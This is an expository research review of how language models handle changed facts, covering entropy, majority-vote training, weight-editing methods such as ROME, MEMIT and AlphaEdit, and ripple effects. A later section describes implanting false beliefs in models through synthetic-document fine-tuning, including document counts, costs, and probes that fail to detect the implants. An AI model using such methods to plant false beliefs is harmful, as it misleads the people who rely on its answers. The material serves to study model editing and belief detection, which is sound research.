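The most relevant evidence on entropy comes from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about facts that change over time, and 694 about disputed facts. The researchers counted a fact as changing if its Wikidata entry had more than one edit. They identified disputed facts by looking for wording that Wikipedia editors had repeatedly changed and restored in articles on controversial subjects.

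If a model has learned several competing answers to a question, its samples should vary more. The table shows the semantic entropy of three models answering from memory. Marjanović and colleagues computed it from the probabilities of whole answers, so the numbers are much larger than in the two-answer example, and only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Model | Static facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
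|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

The paper's abstract reports more internal conflict for changing and disputed facts, but the entropy results are mixed. Changing facts had slightly lower entropy than static ones in Llama-2 and slightly higher in the other two models. Disputed facts stood out in only two of the three models.

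This evidence is limited for two reasons. The models answered at most 13 percent of the static and changing questions correctly, so much of the variation probably came from not knowing the subject at all. And a Wikidata edit may correct a mistake or add a detail when nothing in the world has changed. Still, the results don't support the idea that a model's samples reliably disagree when a fact has changed. They are consistent with the near-chance scores that Elbadry and colleagues found for entropy on changes after the cutoff.

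Marjanović and colleagues also gave the models passages with the correct answer replaced by a similar one. Llama-2 adopted the replacement for 78 percent of the static facts but only 61 percent of the changing ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. Entropy did not predict how far a passage would shift a model's answers (on changing facts, the correlation for Llama-2 was 0.003). A model whose answers vary is therefore not necessarily easier to correct.

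The replacements were false, so this did not test real updates. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes later work by the same group, which found that tests with artificial passages overstate how often models reject a text.

### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would need facts for which a model has learned both the old and new answers. Researchers could take positions that changed hands in the two years before the model's cutoff and keep those for which it gives the newer name when the question includes a date. They would add a control group of equally well-known positions that had not changed hands.

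For each position, the model would answer the plain question 63 times. The share of samples with the newer name would estimate *p*, and comparing single samples with votes of 5, 15 and 63 would show how many updates voting recovers and how many it loses. The result depends mostly on how many updates have *p* above one half and how many have it below. Small base models rarely gave the current answer when van Adrichem and colleagues asked them about recurring events, which suggests that *p* is below one half for many updates. The large models that people use may be quite different.

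The researchers would then repeat the questions with a date, with a correct recent document, and with a false document. Their design could follow *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), which compared single answers with votes over multiple sampled answers, usually 20. In that study, eight models answered medical questions from memory, with conflicting evidence, and with retrieved documents.

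To test the reward, researchers could train three copies of the model on half of the handovers, rewarding one by majority vote, one by a current answer key, and one at random. The random copy is a control, since any further training might disturb what a model knows. If the majority-vote copy lost more updates than the random copy, the majority-vote reward would be the cause. Testing on the other half of the handovers would show whether the damage spreads to questions outside the training set, and a final round with documents would show whether the model had also become harder to correct.

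### Changing what the samples know

Voting amplifies the leading answer, so the most useful remedies change which answer leads. The easiest is to put a date in the question. This can bring out a newer name, as Hossain and colleagues found, but only if the model has learned it. If adding the date raises *p* from 0.3 to 0.7, voting starts to help.

A model can also generate some samples from memory and others with a recent document, and the two sets should be counted separately. Suppose that nine of 30 samples from memory give the updated answer, as do seven of ten samples with the document. The old answer wins by 24 to 16 if the sets are pooled. Separate counts show that most memory samples give the old answer while most document samples give the new one, which is a useful sign that the fact may have changed. The comparison can't show which answer is right, because the document may be false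 or out of date. The ten document samples also all rely on one source, however well they agree.

This suggests weighting votes by source instead of by sample. Suppose seven samples from memory name Wolf, three from memory name Shapiro, two that read the state's website name Shapiro, and one that read a news report names Shapiro. Wolf wins seven to six if each sample gets a vote, but Shapiro wins two to one if memory, the website and the news report get one vote each. Researchers don't appear to have tested this rule on changed facts. Ten old web pages could still outvote a single new one, just as old articles do in the training data, so the weights would have to account for dates and for pages that copy one another.

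A better way of choosing among a model's answers can't replace new information. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to choose using signs such as an answer's length and how similar its reasoning was across samples. On factual questions, the program did better with 18 samples than a plain vote did with 99. But it must be trained on questions with known answers, and one of its signs is how common an answer is, which would favor Wolf. In *SAGE* (2025), where models graded other models' answers, a single web search was more useful than a vote among three models.

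A second model can help if it makes different errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a second model's activations to their error detector improved its detection of self-consistent errors in every test. The overlap is likely to be much larger for a fact that changed after both models' training cutoffs, since both would have learned the same old answer. A second model with a later cutoff would be a better choice.

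The safest course in training is to leave out questions whose answers can change, or to reward answers to them only after an outside check. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check answers before they count toward the vote, and *TRUER* (2026) uses a limited set of labeled problems to learn when a majority is likely to be wrong. For facts about the world, the tool would have to be a search and the labels would need to be current.

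Lin and colleagues tried to protect minority answers without any outside information. Their method gives a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and reduces or skips training on problems that look risky. It cut the share of degraded problems from 60 to 28 percent in the weakest model. But the reward applies only while the winning answer keeps changing between rounds. With 64 samples and an update that appears 30 percent of the time, the old answer would win more than 99 percent of rounds, so the reward would hardly ever apply.

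## What else changes when one fact in a model is edited?

Knowledge editing changes a model's weights so that it states a chosen new fact, without retraining it from scratch. In tests on small models, one edit nearly always changes the intended answer, but it updates only about a fifth of the model's answers about facts that logically follow from the new one. The edited model also tends to stop giving the old answer to questions about the past, where it is still correct, and its other knowledge gets worse as edits accumulate.

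### A layer as a store of facts

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer has two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms the numbers at each token separately. Locate-then-edit methods treat one weight matrix in the feed-forward part, *W*, as a store that turns a key *k* into a value *v*:

*W k* = *v*.

Keys and values are lists of numbers. According to *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025), the key encodes the subject of a fact, such as the United States, and the value encodes a relation and its answer, such as "president" and "Joe Biden". *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) notes that this picture is controversial, because a fact may depend on many weights, each of which may also help store other facts.

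To find the layers that matter, researchers add noise to the subject's tokens until the model loses the right answer. They then restore its internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back. Next, a program records the key at the subject's last token and searches for a new value, *v*′, that makes the new answer likely. Finally, it computes a change to the weights, Δ, such that

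(*W* + Δ) *k* = *v*′.

ROME, a method from 2022, makes a change of this kind in a single layer. The smallest change that satisfies the equation is

Δ = (*v*′ − *W k*) *k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*),

where *k*ᵀ is the key written as a row, so that *k*ᵀ*k* is its squared length. This formula also shows how an edit spills over. If another fact has the key *k*₂, its output moves by (*v*′ − *W k*) multiplied by *k*ᵀ*k*₂ / *k*ᵀ*k*. When that ratio is 0.1, the other fact gets a tenth of the push meant for the edited one. ROME's own formula uses statistics about typical keys to reduce this spillover.

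MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, can edit thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It looks for the Δ that minimizes

‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₁ − *V*₁‖² + ‖(*W* + Δ)*K*₀ − *V*₀‖².

The columns of *K*₁ are the keys of the facts to edit, and those of *V*₁ are their new values. *K*₀ and *V*₀ hold the keys and values of facts to preserve, and ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The first term measures how far the new facts are from their targets, and the second how far the preserved facts have moved. Nobody can list everything a model knows, so *K*₀ usually comes from a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. With a similar term for facts edited earlier, whose keys form *K*ₚ, the solution is

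Δ = *R K*₁ᵀ (*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ + *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here *R* = *V*₁ − *W K*₁ is the difference between the new values and the current outputs, ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ⁻¹ inverts a matrix.

The two goals compete, since a change that fits the new facts better may disturb the old ones more. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, therefore dropped the preservation term and allowed only changes that leave the preserved keys alone:

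Δ = *R K*₁ᵀ*P* (*K*ₚ*K*ₚᵀ*P* + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹.

*I* is the identity matrix, and *P* is a projection matrix with *P K*₀ = 0, so it removes any part of a key that the preserved keys also use. Suppose that keys had only three numbers and that the third was 0 in every preserved key. *P* would keep the third number and set the first two to 0, so an edit would affect only keys whose third number was not 0, and no preserved fact would change. But a new fact whose key also had 0 in third place could not be edited. Real keys have thousands of numbers and rarely leave a direction completely unused, so AlphaEdit treats directions that the preserved keys barely use as unused.

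Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in Llama-3-8B, using deliberately false answers from the CounterFact dataset. AlphaEdit made the new answer more probable than the old one in 98.9 percent of cases, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. But the model's score on neighboring facts, which should not have changed, fell from 89.5 percent to 67.9 percent with AlphaEdit and 51.6 percent with MEMIT. AlphaEdit's projection reduces interference but doesn't eliminate it, perhaps because many of those neighbors were not in the sample of facts it protects.

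### One change of president

Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as US president in January 2025. Suppose a developer edits an older model so that it names Trump as president, and changes nothing else.

| Question | Before | After | What the edit should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the president? | Joe Biden | Donald Trump | Change the answer directly |
| Who is the first lady? | Jill Biden | Melania Trump | Change it, because Melania Trump is his wife |
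| Is Joe Biden a former president? | No | Yes | Change it |
| Who is the vice president? | Kamala Harris | JD Vance | Nothing; this needs its own edit |
| Who was president in 2023? | Joe Biden | Joe Biden | Leave it alone |
| Where was Joe Biden born? | Scranton | Scranton | Leave it alone |

None of the formulas has a term for the first lady. A model has probably seen "First Lady Jill Biden" many times in training and can repeat it without working out who is married to the president. The preservation term may even protect this outdated answer. If the fact is in the Wikipedia sample, the method tries to keep it, because nothing in the sample marks which facts depend on the presidency.

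Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term "ripple effect" for the other changes that an edit implies. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, they introduce RippleEdits, a test for these changes. Some of its questions cover logical consequences, such as the first lady in the example. Others combine the edited fact with a second fact, use another name for the subject, or check facts that should stay the same. They counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

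The editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent correct, depending on the model and the set of facts. They did well when a question only used another name for the subject. Questions about logical consequences were harder, especially for well-known subjects. On GPT-J, an older open model, the editing method ROME got 53.8 percent of these questions right for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones. Popular subjects have more facts connected to them, and the US presidency surely has some of the most.

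Scores for popular subjects were still low in 2025. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3-8B on the questions about them after each edit. The model got 18.6 percent of the logical consequences right when edited with MEMIT, and 23.7 percent when edited with the best of the four methods tested.

A model could also fail because it doesn't know who the new president's wife is. To test this, Dong and colleagues kept only the questions for which Llama-3-8B knew the connecting fact. A revised version of MEMIT scored 19.5 percent on those questions and 19.3 percent on the full set. Putting the connecting fact into the prompt raised the score to 33.1 percent. So the model usually had the information it needed but didn't combine it with the edit.

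When an edit fails to carry over to a related fact, the model often gives neither the old answer nor the correct one. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers that the 7-billion-weight LLaMA gave after ROME edits. Only 20.5 percent repeated the original answer. In 45 percent the model wrote something like "unknown", and the other 34.5 percent were different wrong answers or unrelated text. An edit meant to remove one outdated answer can therefore lead the model to fabricate answers to related questions, and a user couldn't tell this from the edited answer.

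### Overwriting a fact and dating it

Overwriting is the right way to correct something false that a model has learned, but when the world changes, the old answer remains true for its own dates. *History Matters* (Yin, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits preserve these old answers, using 8,820 series of dated facts such as successive US presidents. After a ROME edit, GPT-J correctly answered 99.99 percent of dated questions about the new fact but only 2.41 percent of those about the old one, even though it could recall the old fact before the edit and the edit included the new fact's dates.

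Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM Edit*, offer an explanation. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts about the same subject with an old date and a new one, and compared its internal states at the subject's last token. In the layers where edits usually go, the two states were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97. For the two keys,

‖Δ*k*(new) − Δ*k*(old)‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖ · ‖*k*(new) − *k*(old)‖,

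so if the keys are nearly equal, the edit adds nearly the same thing for both dates. The keys are exactly equal when the date comes after the subject, as in "president of the United States in 2023", because a model of this kind computes each token's state only from the text up to that point. When the date comes first, the limit is less strict than the researchers suggest. A cosine of 0.97 still allows two vectors of equal length to differ by about a quarter of that length.

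Their method, PRISM Edit, therefore writes one value that has to work for every date. In the presidential example, a program would search for a value that makes Trump likely when the prompt is about 2025 or has no date, and Biden likely when it is about 2023. The model's later layers combine this value with the date and produce the matching name. On Llama-3, PRISM Edit beat the best earlier method by 23.3 points on a measure of consistency between dates and by 33.7 points on undated questions about the present. When Huang and colleagues blocked date information in the early layers, the consistency score fell from 74 to 23, which is good evidence that the edited model was using the date.

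The developer still has to supply both answers and their dates. The undated answer doesn't expire, so the model will keep naming Trump after he leaves office unless someone edits the model again.

A record outside the model's weights can directly store when each fact was true. The memory system in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) keeps the date each fact became valid, the date it stopped being valid, and a link to its replacement. Ordinary searches return only current facts, but the old ones stay in the record. A program could use the dates to find who was president in 2023, although the paper does not evaluate questions about the past.

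### Damage that builds up

Keeping a model current by editing would take a great many edits, and each one slightly disturbs other facts. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes a slow loss followed by a sudden collapse, which began after about 1,400 edits for MEMIT on GPT-J but much sooner in other tests. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports the average of three scores, each between 0 and 1, for the edited questions, rephrased versions of them, and unrelated questions.

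| Method | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

AlphaEdit lost most on the unrelated questions, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.56.

The damage can extend to general ability. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical editing, a model scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam with four options per question. After 50 MEMIT edits, it scored about 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. After 50 AlphaEdit edits instead, its score fell by 0.7 to 2.6 points.

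*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) extended the original tests and found that AlphaEdit also has limits. It confirmed that the method works for 2,000 edits on the models Fang and colleagues had used. But after 5,000 edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in only 48 or 49 percent of cases on all four models tested, no better than chance. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the free directions had run out, as in the example of keys with three numbers. However, GPT-J was back at 98 percent after 10,000 edits, which this explanation doesn't predict, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real. Over the same 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1.

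The method barely worked on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers are built differently. Edited models also wrote incoherent text, even when their probability scores were excellent. A bug in the published code may be partly responsible, but Suresh and Hariharan could not separate its effect from that of the edits. Either way, a test that only compares the probabilities of two answers would miss the incoherence.

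### Editing under realistic conditions

Many editing studies use a lenient test called teacher forcing, which supplies the correct preceding tokens when scoring each token of an answer. No user could do this. In a study by He and colleagues, models instead wrote their own answers after a long series of edits. The researchers compared the editing methods with a simple baseline of their own, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which leaves the weights alone, stores the new facts as text, searches for one relevant to the question, and adds it to the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama-3.1-8B on one set of factual questions.

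| Method | Edited facts | Rephrased questions | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit's score of 8.4 percent on unrelated questions is low partly because the unedited model got only 14.3 percent right. The edits still reduced the number of correct answers by about two-fifths. The largest difference is in the last column, which covers reasoning from the new fact, reversed relations and other names for the subject. SCR answered more than five times as many of these questions correctly as AlphaEdit did.

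Cohen and colleagues had seen the same pattern two years earlier. Simply writing the new fact at the start of the prompt beat ROME by more than 10 points on one model and by 29 on another. A likely reason is that a model can combine a sentence in its prompt with other facts as it writes, while an edit mostly changes the answer to one kind of question. (Weight edits to the current year were similarly narrow, as van Adrichem and colleagues found.)

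SCR still got more than half of the consequences wrong, and it can help only if its search finds the right text. The text also has to be in the prompt every time, whereas an edit stays in the weights.

He and colleagues also tested a small reasoning model on mathematics problems before and after editing it. Its average score was 53.5 percent before editing. After 100 edits, it was 53.1 percent with AlphaEdit and zero with ROME. AlphaEdit can evidently leave a model's reasoning almost intact, though that reasoning sometimes led the model back to the old fact.

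### Editing the neighbors too

One response to the ripple problem is to edit the consequences along with the fact. Dong and colleagues' ChainEdit uses rules drawn largely from Wikidata, such as "the first lady is the spouse of the president". After a change of president, it queries the model for the new president's wife and adds the resulting fact about the first lady to the same batch of edits. This raised MEMIT's score on logical consequences from 18.6 to 58.7 percent on Llama-3-8B. The share of original edits that worked fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent because MEMIT handles several edits to one subject poorly. A revised version brought it back to 98.2 percent.

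ChainEdit depends on having the right rules, and some rules don't determine a single answer. If an edit makes Alice and Carol sisters, the rule that sisters share a father doesn't show whose father should change. Each new fact can also trigger further rules, so the number of edits may grow quickly. No rule could derive the new vice president from the new president's name.

Editing more facts also creates more chances to damage others. In Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, five existing methods edited each fact along with its neighbors on GPT-J. On average, they correctly changed 62.5 percent of the related facts that should change, but they also broke 64.7 percent of those that should have stayed. (The first figure isn't comparable with the 18.6 percent that Dong and colleagues found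 for MEMIT alone, which did not edit the neighbors.)

The paper's method, JNO, plans the new values for a fact and its neighbors together. It keeps changes smaller where a key is close to one it should preserve, and it skips an edit if the plan doesn't make the new answers likely enough. On Llama-3-8B, JNO got 72.1 percent of logical consequences right, against 63.1 percent for the best competing method. For facts about the subject that should not change, the scores were 72.4 and 58.7 percent.

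More than a quarter of the answers in both groups were still wrong. JNO also skipped 3.7 percent of the requested edits, and it needs an accurate list of neighbors for every fact. When the researchers audited their automatically built lists, about one in ten contained an error or a conflict.

*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) tries to limit the damage without listing any neighboring facts. It fine-tunes one weight matrix on the new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer and doesn't control what happens to the alternatives. KLOD stops raising it at a set level, 0.85 in the main tests, and penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the alternatives. Suppose a model gives Biden 0.80, Trump 0.10 and Harris 0.10. Ideally, KLOD would raise Trump to 0.85 and divide the remaining 0.15 between Biden and Harris in the old ratio of eight to one, or about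 0.133 and 0.017.

After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, KLOD preserved 44.75 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions. A similar fine-tuning method without KLOD's limits preserved only 1.87 percent. Both methods got nearly all the edited questions right, but on rephrased versions KLOD scored 47.4 percent and the other method 55.8 percent. On Qwen2.5-7B, KLOD did better on both the rephrased and the unrelated questions.

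With KLOD, more than half of Llama-3-8B's answers to unrelated questions still changed, and Jeong and colleagues write that the method "mitigates, rather than eliminates" the damage. Its penalty also cannot update the model's answer about the first lady when the president changes. The 3,000 edits were easier to make than real updates would be, because the model trained on all of them together over several passes, while news arrives a little at a time.

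## Does an edited model stand by its new fact when it checks itself?

Whether an edited model stands by its new fact depends mostly on how the fact was added. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that, when challenged, a model often gives up a fact added by a prompt or a targeted weight edit. A model trained on thousands of documents that support the fact usually defends it, even though the facts tested were false. A self-check therefore shows how firmly a claim is embedded in the model rather than whether the claim is true.

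The researchers call this firmness belief depth and look for three signs of it: the model uses the fact in related tasks, keeps to it under scrutiny and challenge, and represents it internally much as it represents ordinary knowledge. One of their false facts is that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A model that had only memorized the sentence could repeat it when asked about cakes, but one with a deeper belief would also write 450°F into the code for a smart oven, or allow for extra oven wear when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.

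### Prompts, weight edits and synthetic documents

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. They then used three methods to implant the fact in Llama 3.3 70B. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they split the description into single-sentence edits and applied them with AlphaEdit, which is designed to leave protected facts unchanged.

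The third method, synthetic document fine-tuning, trains the model on invented news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents that support the fact. The researchers generated 40,000 documents per fact. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages because the model otherwise tended to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. The generated documents came to about 20 million tokens per fact and cost about $80 to generate.

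| Class of fact | Number | Example of an implanted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed an uprising in December 2024 |

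Kansas voters actually rejected the amendment, and the Syrian government fell. The model's training data contradicts the false claim about Kansas but not the one about Syria, which concerns events after its cutoff. The published list for the after-cutoff class also includes entries that closely resemble real events, such as the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, so the results for that class are harder to interpret.

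Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the implanted facts in practical tasks and estimates, though it used the egregious ones less. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a fact and left the others unchanged. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it was built for short statements rather than whole stories, but adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help.

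Variety seems to be a large part of why the documents work. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but used only paraphrases of the original description, the model did about as well on direct questions, though it used the fact much less in related tasks.

### Under challenge

In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced agreement with the implanted facts only slightly in the document-trained models but substantially in the prompted ones. Asked about the Kansas amendment, the document-trained model still answered that it had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted and AlphaEdit versions answered that voters had defeated it.

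The researchers also asked the models to find the errors in a text that supported the implanted fact. The document-trained models usually missed the false claim unless it was egregious. One of them used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticize a text about it, so a model can fail to apply knowledge it still has.

In a third test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the implanted fact over four turns. The document-trained models mostly held their position and sometimes tried to persuade Claude, while the prompted models often conceded. Some of Claude's arguments were weak. In the published debate about Kansas, it argued mainly that a four-point margin was too narrow to change the law immediately, which is no reason to doubt that the amendment passed.

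Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and varied how long it thought before answering. Their methods included asking for up to 30 steps of reasoning, or for anything from five seconds to a full working day of thought. None of the methods consistently weakened the false beliefs, and beyond about 1,200 tokens the model repeated itself.

The model switched between the false fact and the true one in at most 10 percent of its reasoning traces. When it switched, it usually moved toward whatever seemed plausible as it reasoned, rejecting egregious false facts and accepting more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that current training doesn't reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs, so a model trained to question them might behave differently.

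Contradictory search results weakened the implanted beliefs much more than scrutiny or argument did, although false search results also swayed the original model.

### Can a probe see the difference?

Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to false claims they had implanted in models. Whether the claims were implanted by prompting or by training on documents, the probe classified most of them as true, except for the most egregious. But the prompted models had abandoned many of those claims when challenged, so a "true" reading from this probe is weak evidence that a model deeply believes a claim.

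A stricter test used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in it. The researchers added 20 facts they had not implanted, then tested a probe on each of the 60 after training it on the other 59. The probe classified most of the false facts as false, but it classified all of the document-trained ones from after the cutoff, and three of the five from before it, as true. Even when the probe was right about a false fact, it may have been responding to something other than falsehood. For instance, the synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, and the probe appeared to respond to this.

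The model might also be role-playing a belief in the new fact rather than holding it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures cannot distinguish the two, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises the same concern about synthetic documents. There is some evidence against simple pretense. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that told it to pretend a false fact was true, it stopped asserting the fact without the instruction. For someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, though, a false claim is equally harmful whether the model believes it or is pretending.

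### Surviving scrutiny is weak evidence of truth

If a developer makes a shallow edit, the model may reject a correct update when it checks its own answer. A deep edit survives that check, but it would also survive if the new fact were false.

How much a self-check reveals depends on how often true and false claims pass it:

odds of truth after passing = odds before × P(pass | true) / P(pass | false).

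Suppose that after thorough training, 95 percent of both true and false claims pass the check. The ratio of the two pass rates is 1, so passing tells us nothing about whether a claim is true. If only half of the false claims pass, the ratio is 1.9, and passing raises a claim's probability of being true from 50 percent to about 66 percent. Self-scrutiny may help against claims like the inverse cube law, which conflict with much of what the model knows. It is much less useful for a claim about who won an election, because either result would fit with almost everything else the model has learned.

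Signs that the training documents are unreliable also seem to have little influence on what the model believes. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of each document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregiously false facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others.

Common sense can even lead a model to the wrong version of events. For the after-cutoff class, the researchers chose newsworthy events, such as the fall of the Syrian government, and these tended to be surprising. The unedited model often favored the false versions, in which the events had not happened, because they seemed more plausible. A model that checks news against its older knowledge may therefore reject true reports because they are unexpected.

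### Would a correct update do better?

Correct updates are probably at least as easy to implant as equally plausible false ones. The probability that the original model assigned to a false claim was a good predictor of how well the claim was implanted (r² was near 0.6 on most measures), so a routine change of governor should be easier to implant than a surprising piece of news. The researchers used the same document method to implant the 20 true facts in the probe experiment. The probe generally classified these facts as true, but the researchers did not report whether the model defended them when challenged.

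In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B toward the right answers to 1,000 factual questions, most of which it had been getting wrong. Editing with AlphaEdit raised the share of exactly correct answers from 18.1 to 78.0 percent. The researchers then asked the edited models to consult their own memory and choose between the original answer and the correct one, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third option. The models chose the correct answer much less often than their usual scores suggested. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance.

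The gap is somewhat exaggerated because one of the usual scores gives the model parts of the right answer. The edits may also have failed to carry over to a multiple-choice format, which would not necessarily mean that the old belief was intact. Still, the model could reject these edits when checking itself, even though they were correct. The questions were about lasting facts, such as which fictional universe Superman belongs to, so the result could differ for facts that have changed.

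### What would a rational revision look like?

A developer who wants a model to accept good updates and resist bad ones needs a standard for how its beliefs should change. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that editing research lacks such a standard, and they list 12 open problems, several of them inherited from the philosophy of belief revision.

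How a model should respond to new information depends on what else it believes, and researchers rarely check those background beliefs in edited models. A new fact can also be true in several ways. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it is unclear whether it should conclude that both are American or that both are Canadian. And an edit usually comes without a source or evidence that would indicate how much weight it deserves.

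It is also unclear what an edit should revise. A language model may have beliefs of its own, or it may imitate the beliefs of many writers. Its confidence may be in its token probabilities or in phrases such as "I am 80% sure", and an edit can change one without changing the other. Models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, and Hase and colleagues see little reason why a few more steps of this training would amount to rational revision.

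They do describe what a coherent change would be in a simplified world. Their ideal reasoner starts as if it had seen each of *K* possible answers once, then counts the sentences that support each one. If *n*ₐ of *N* sentences give answer *a*, then

*p*(*a*) = (1 + *n*ₐ) / (*K* + *N*).

Suppose there are four possible answers and 16 sentences, all naming the old one. The old answer has a probability of 17/20, or 0.85, and the new one has 0.05. To raise the new answer to 0.95, an edit would have to count as 360 sentences. Overturning an answer with a long record behind it takes strong evidence, so the right probability after an edit is undefined unless the strength of the edit's evidence is specified.

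The change should also carry over to connected facts. For a governor *g* and a lieutenant governor *l*,

*p*(*l*) = Σ *p*(*l* | *g*) *p*(*g*), summed over the possible governors.

Suppose a model gives John Fetterman a 0.90 chance of being Pennsylvania's lieutenant governor if Tom Wolf is governor, and 0.02 if Josh Shapiro is. An update lowers the probability that Wolf is governor from 0.95 to 0.05 and raises Shapiro's from 0.05 to 0.95. Fetterman's probability should then fall from about 0.86 to 0.06. If it stays at 0.86, the update has changed the model's probabilities for governor but not the probability for lieutenant governor that depends on them.

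Hase and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial world in which, for example, a person's school makes some occupations more likely. After an edit, the model always gave the new answer. But when the edit should also have changed the most likely answer to a connected question, the model got that answer right only 1 percent of the time. Its probabilities for the connected facts differed from the ideal ones by 0.59 on average, compared with 0.34 before the edit. The model had only 83 million weights and had not mastered words such as "not" even before editing, so a larger one might do better.

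### Confidence after an edit

Recent measurements suggest that editing also disturbs calibration. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, tested ten small models with ROME, MEND (another weight-editing method) and IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt. They grouped answers by token probability and computed the signed gap

Σ (*n*ᵦ/*N*) × (confidence − accuracy),

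where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. A negative result means underconfidence. If 85 percent of the answers match the edit but their average probability is only 65 percent, the gap is −20 points.

On reworded questions, the editing methods ROME and IKE made most of the models more underconfident. MEND was less consistent and sometimes failed to implant the fact. The researchers suggest that the underconfidence arises because an edit succeeds once the new answer is clearly the most likely one, and nothing raises its probability further to match the model's accuracy. Models trained on human preferences tended to be overconfident, which partly canceled the effect.

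These edits were also false. One changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, and the model was scored as accurate if it repeated that claim. Lower confidence in the claim would be an improvement, since it is false in the real world. *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise found that weight edits consistently increased uncertainty. *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge* (2025) describes a way to raise a model's confidence in edited facts, but a developer would want that only for edits known to be correct.

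Editing can also damage a model's judgment of facts that nobody edited. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B passages that agreed or conflicted with its memory, and measured the model's confidence by the gap between the log probabilities of the two competing answers. After 1,000 edits to other facts, the error rate in the most confident quarter of the model's decisions rose from 21.7 to 34.2 percent.

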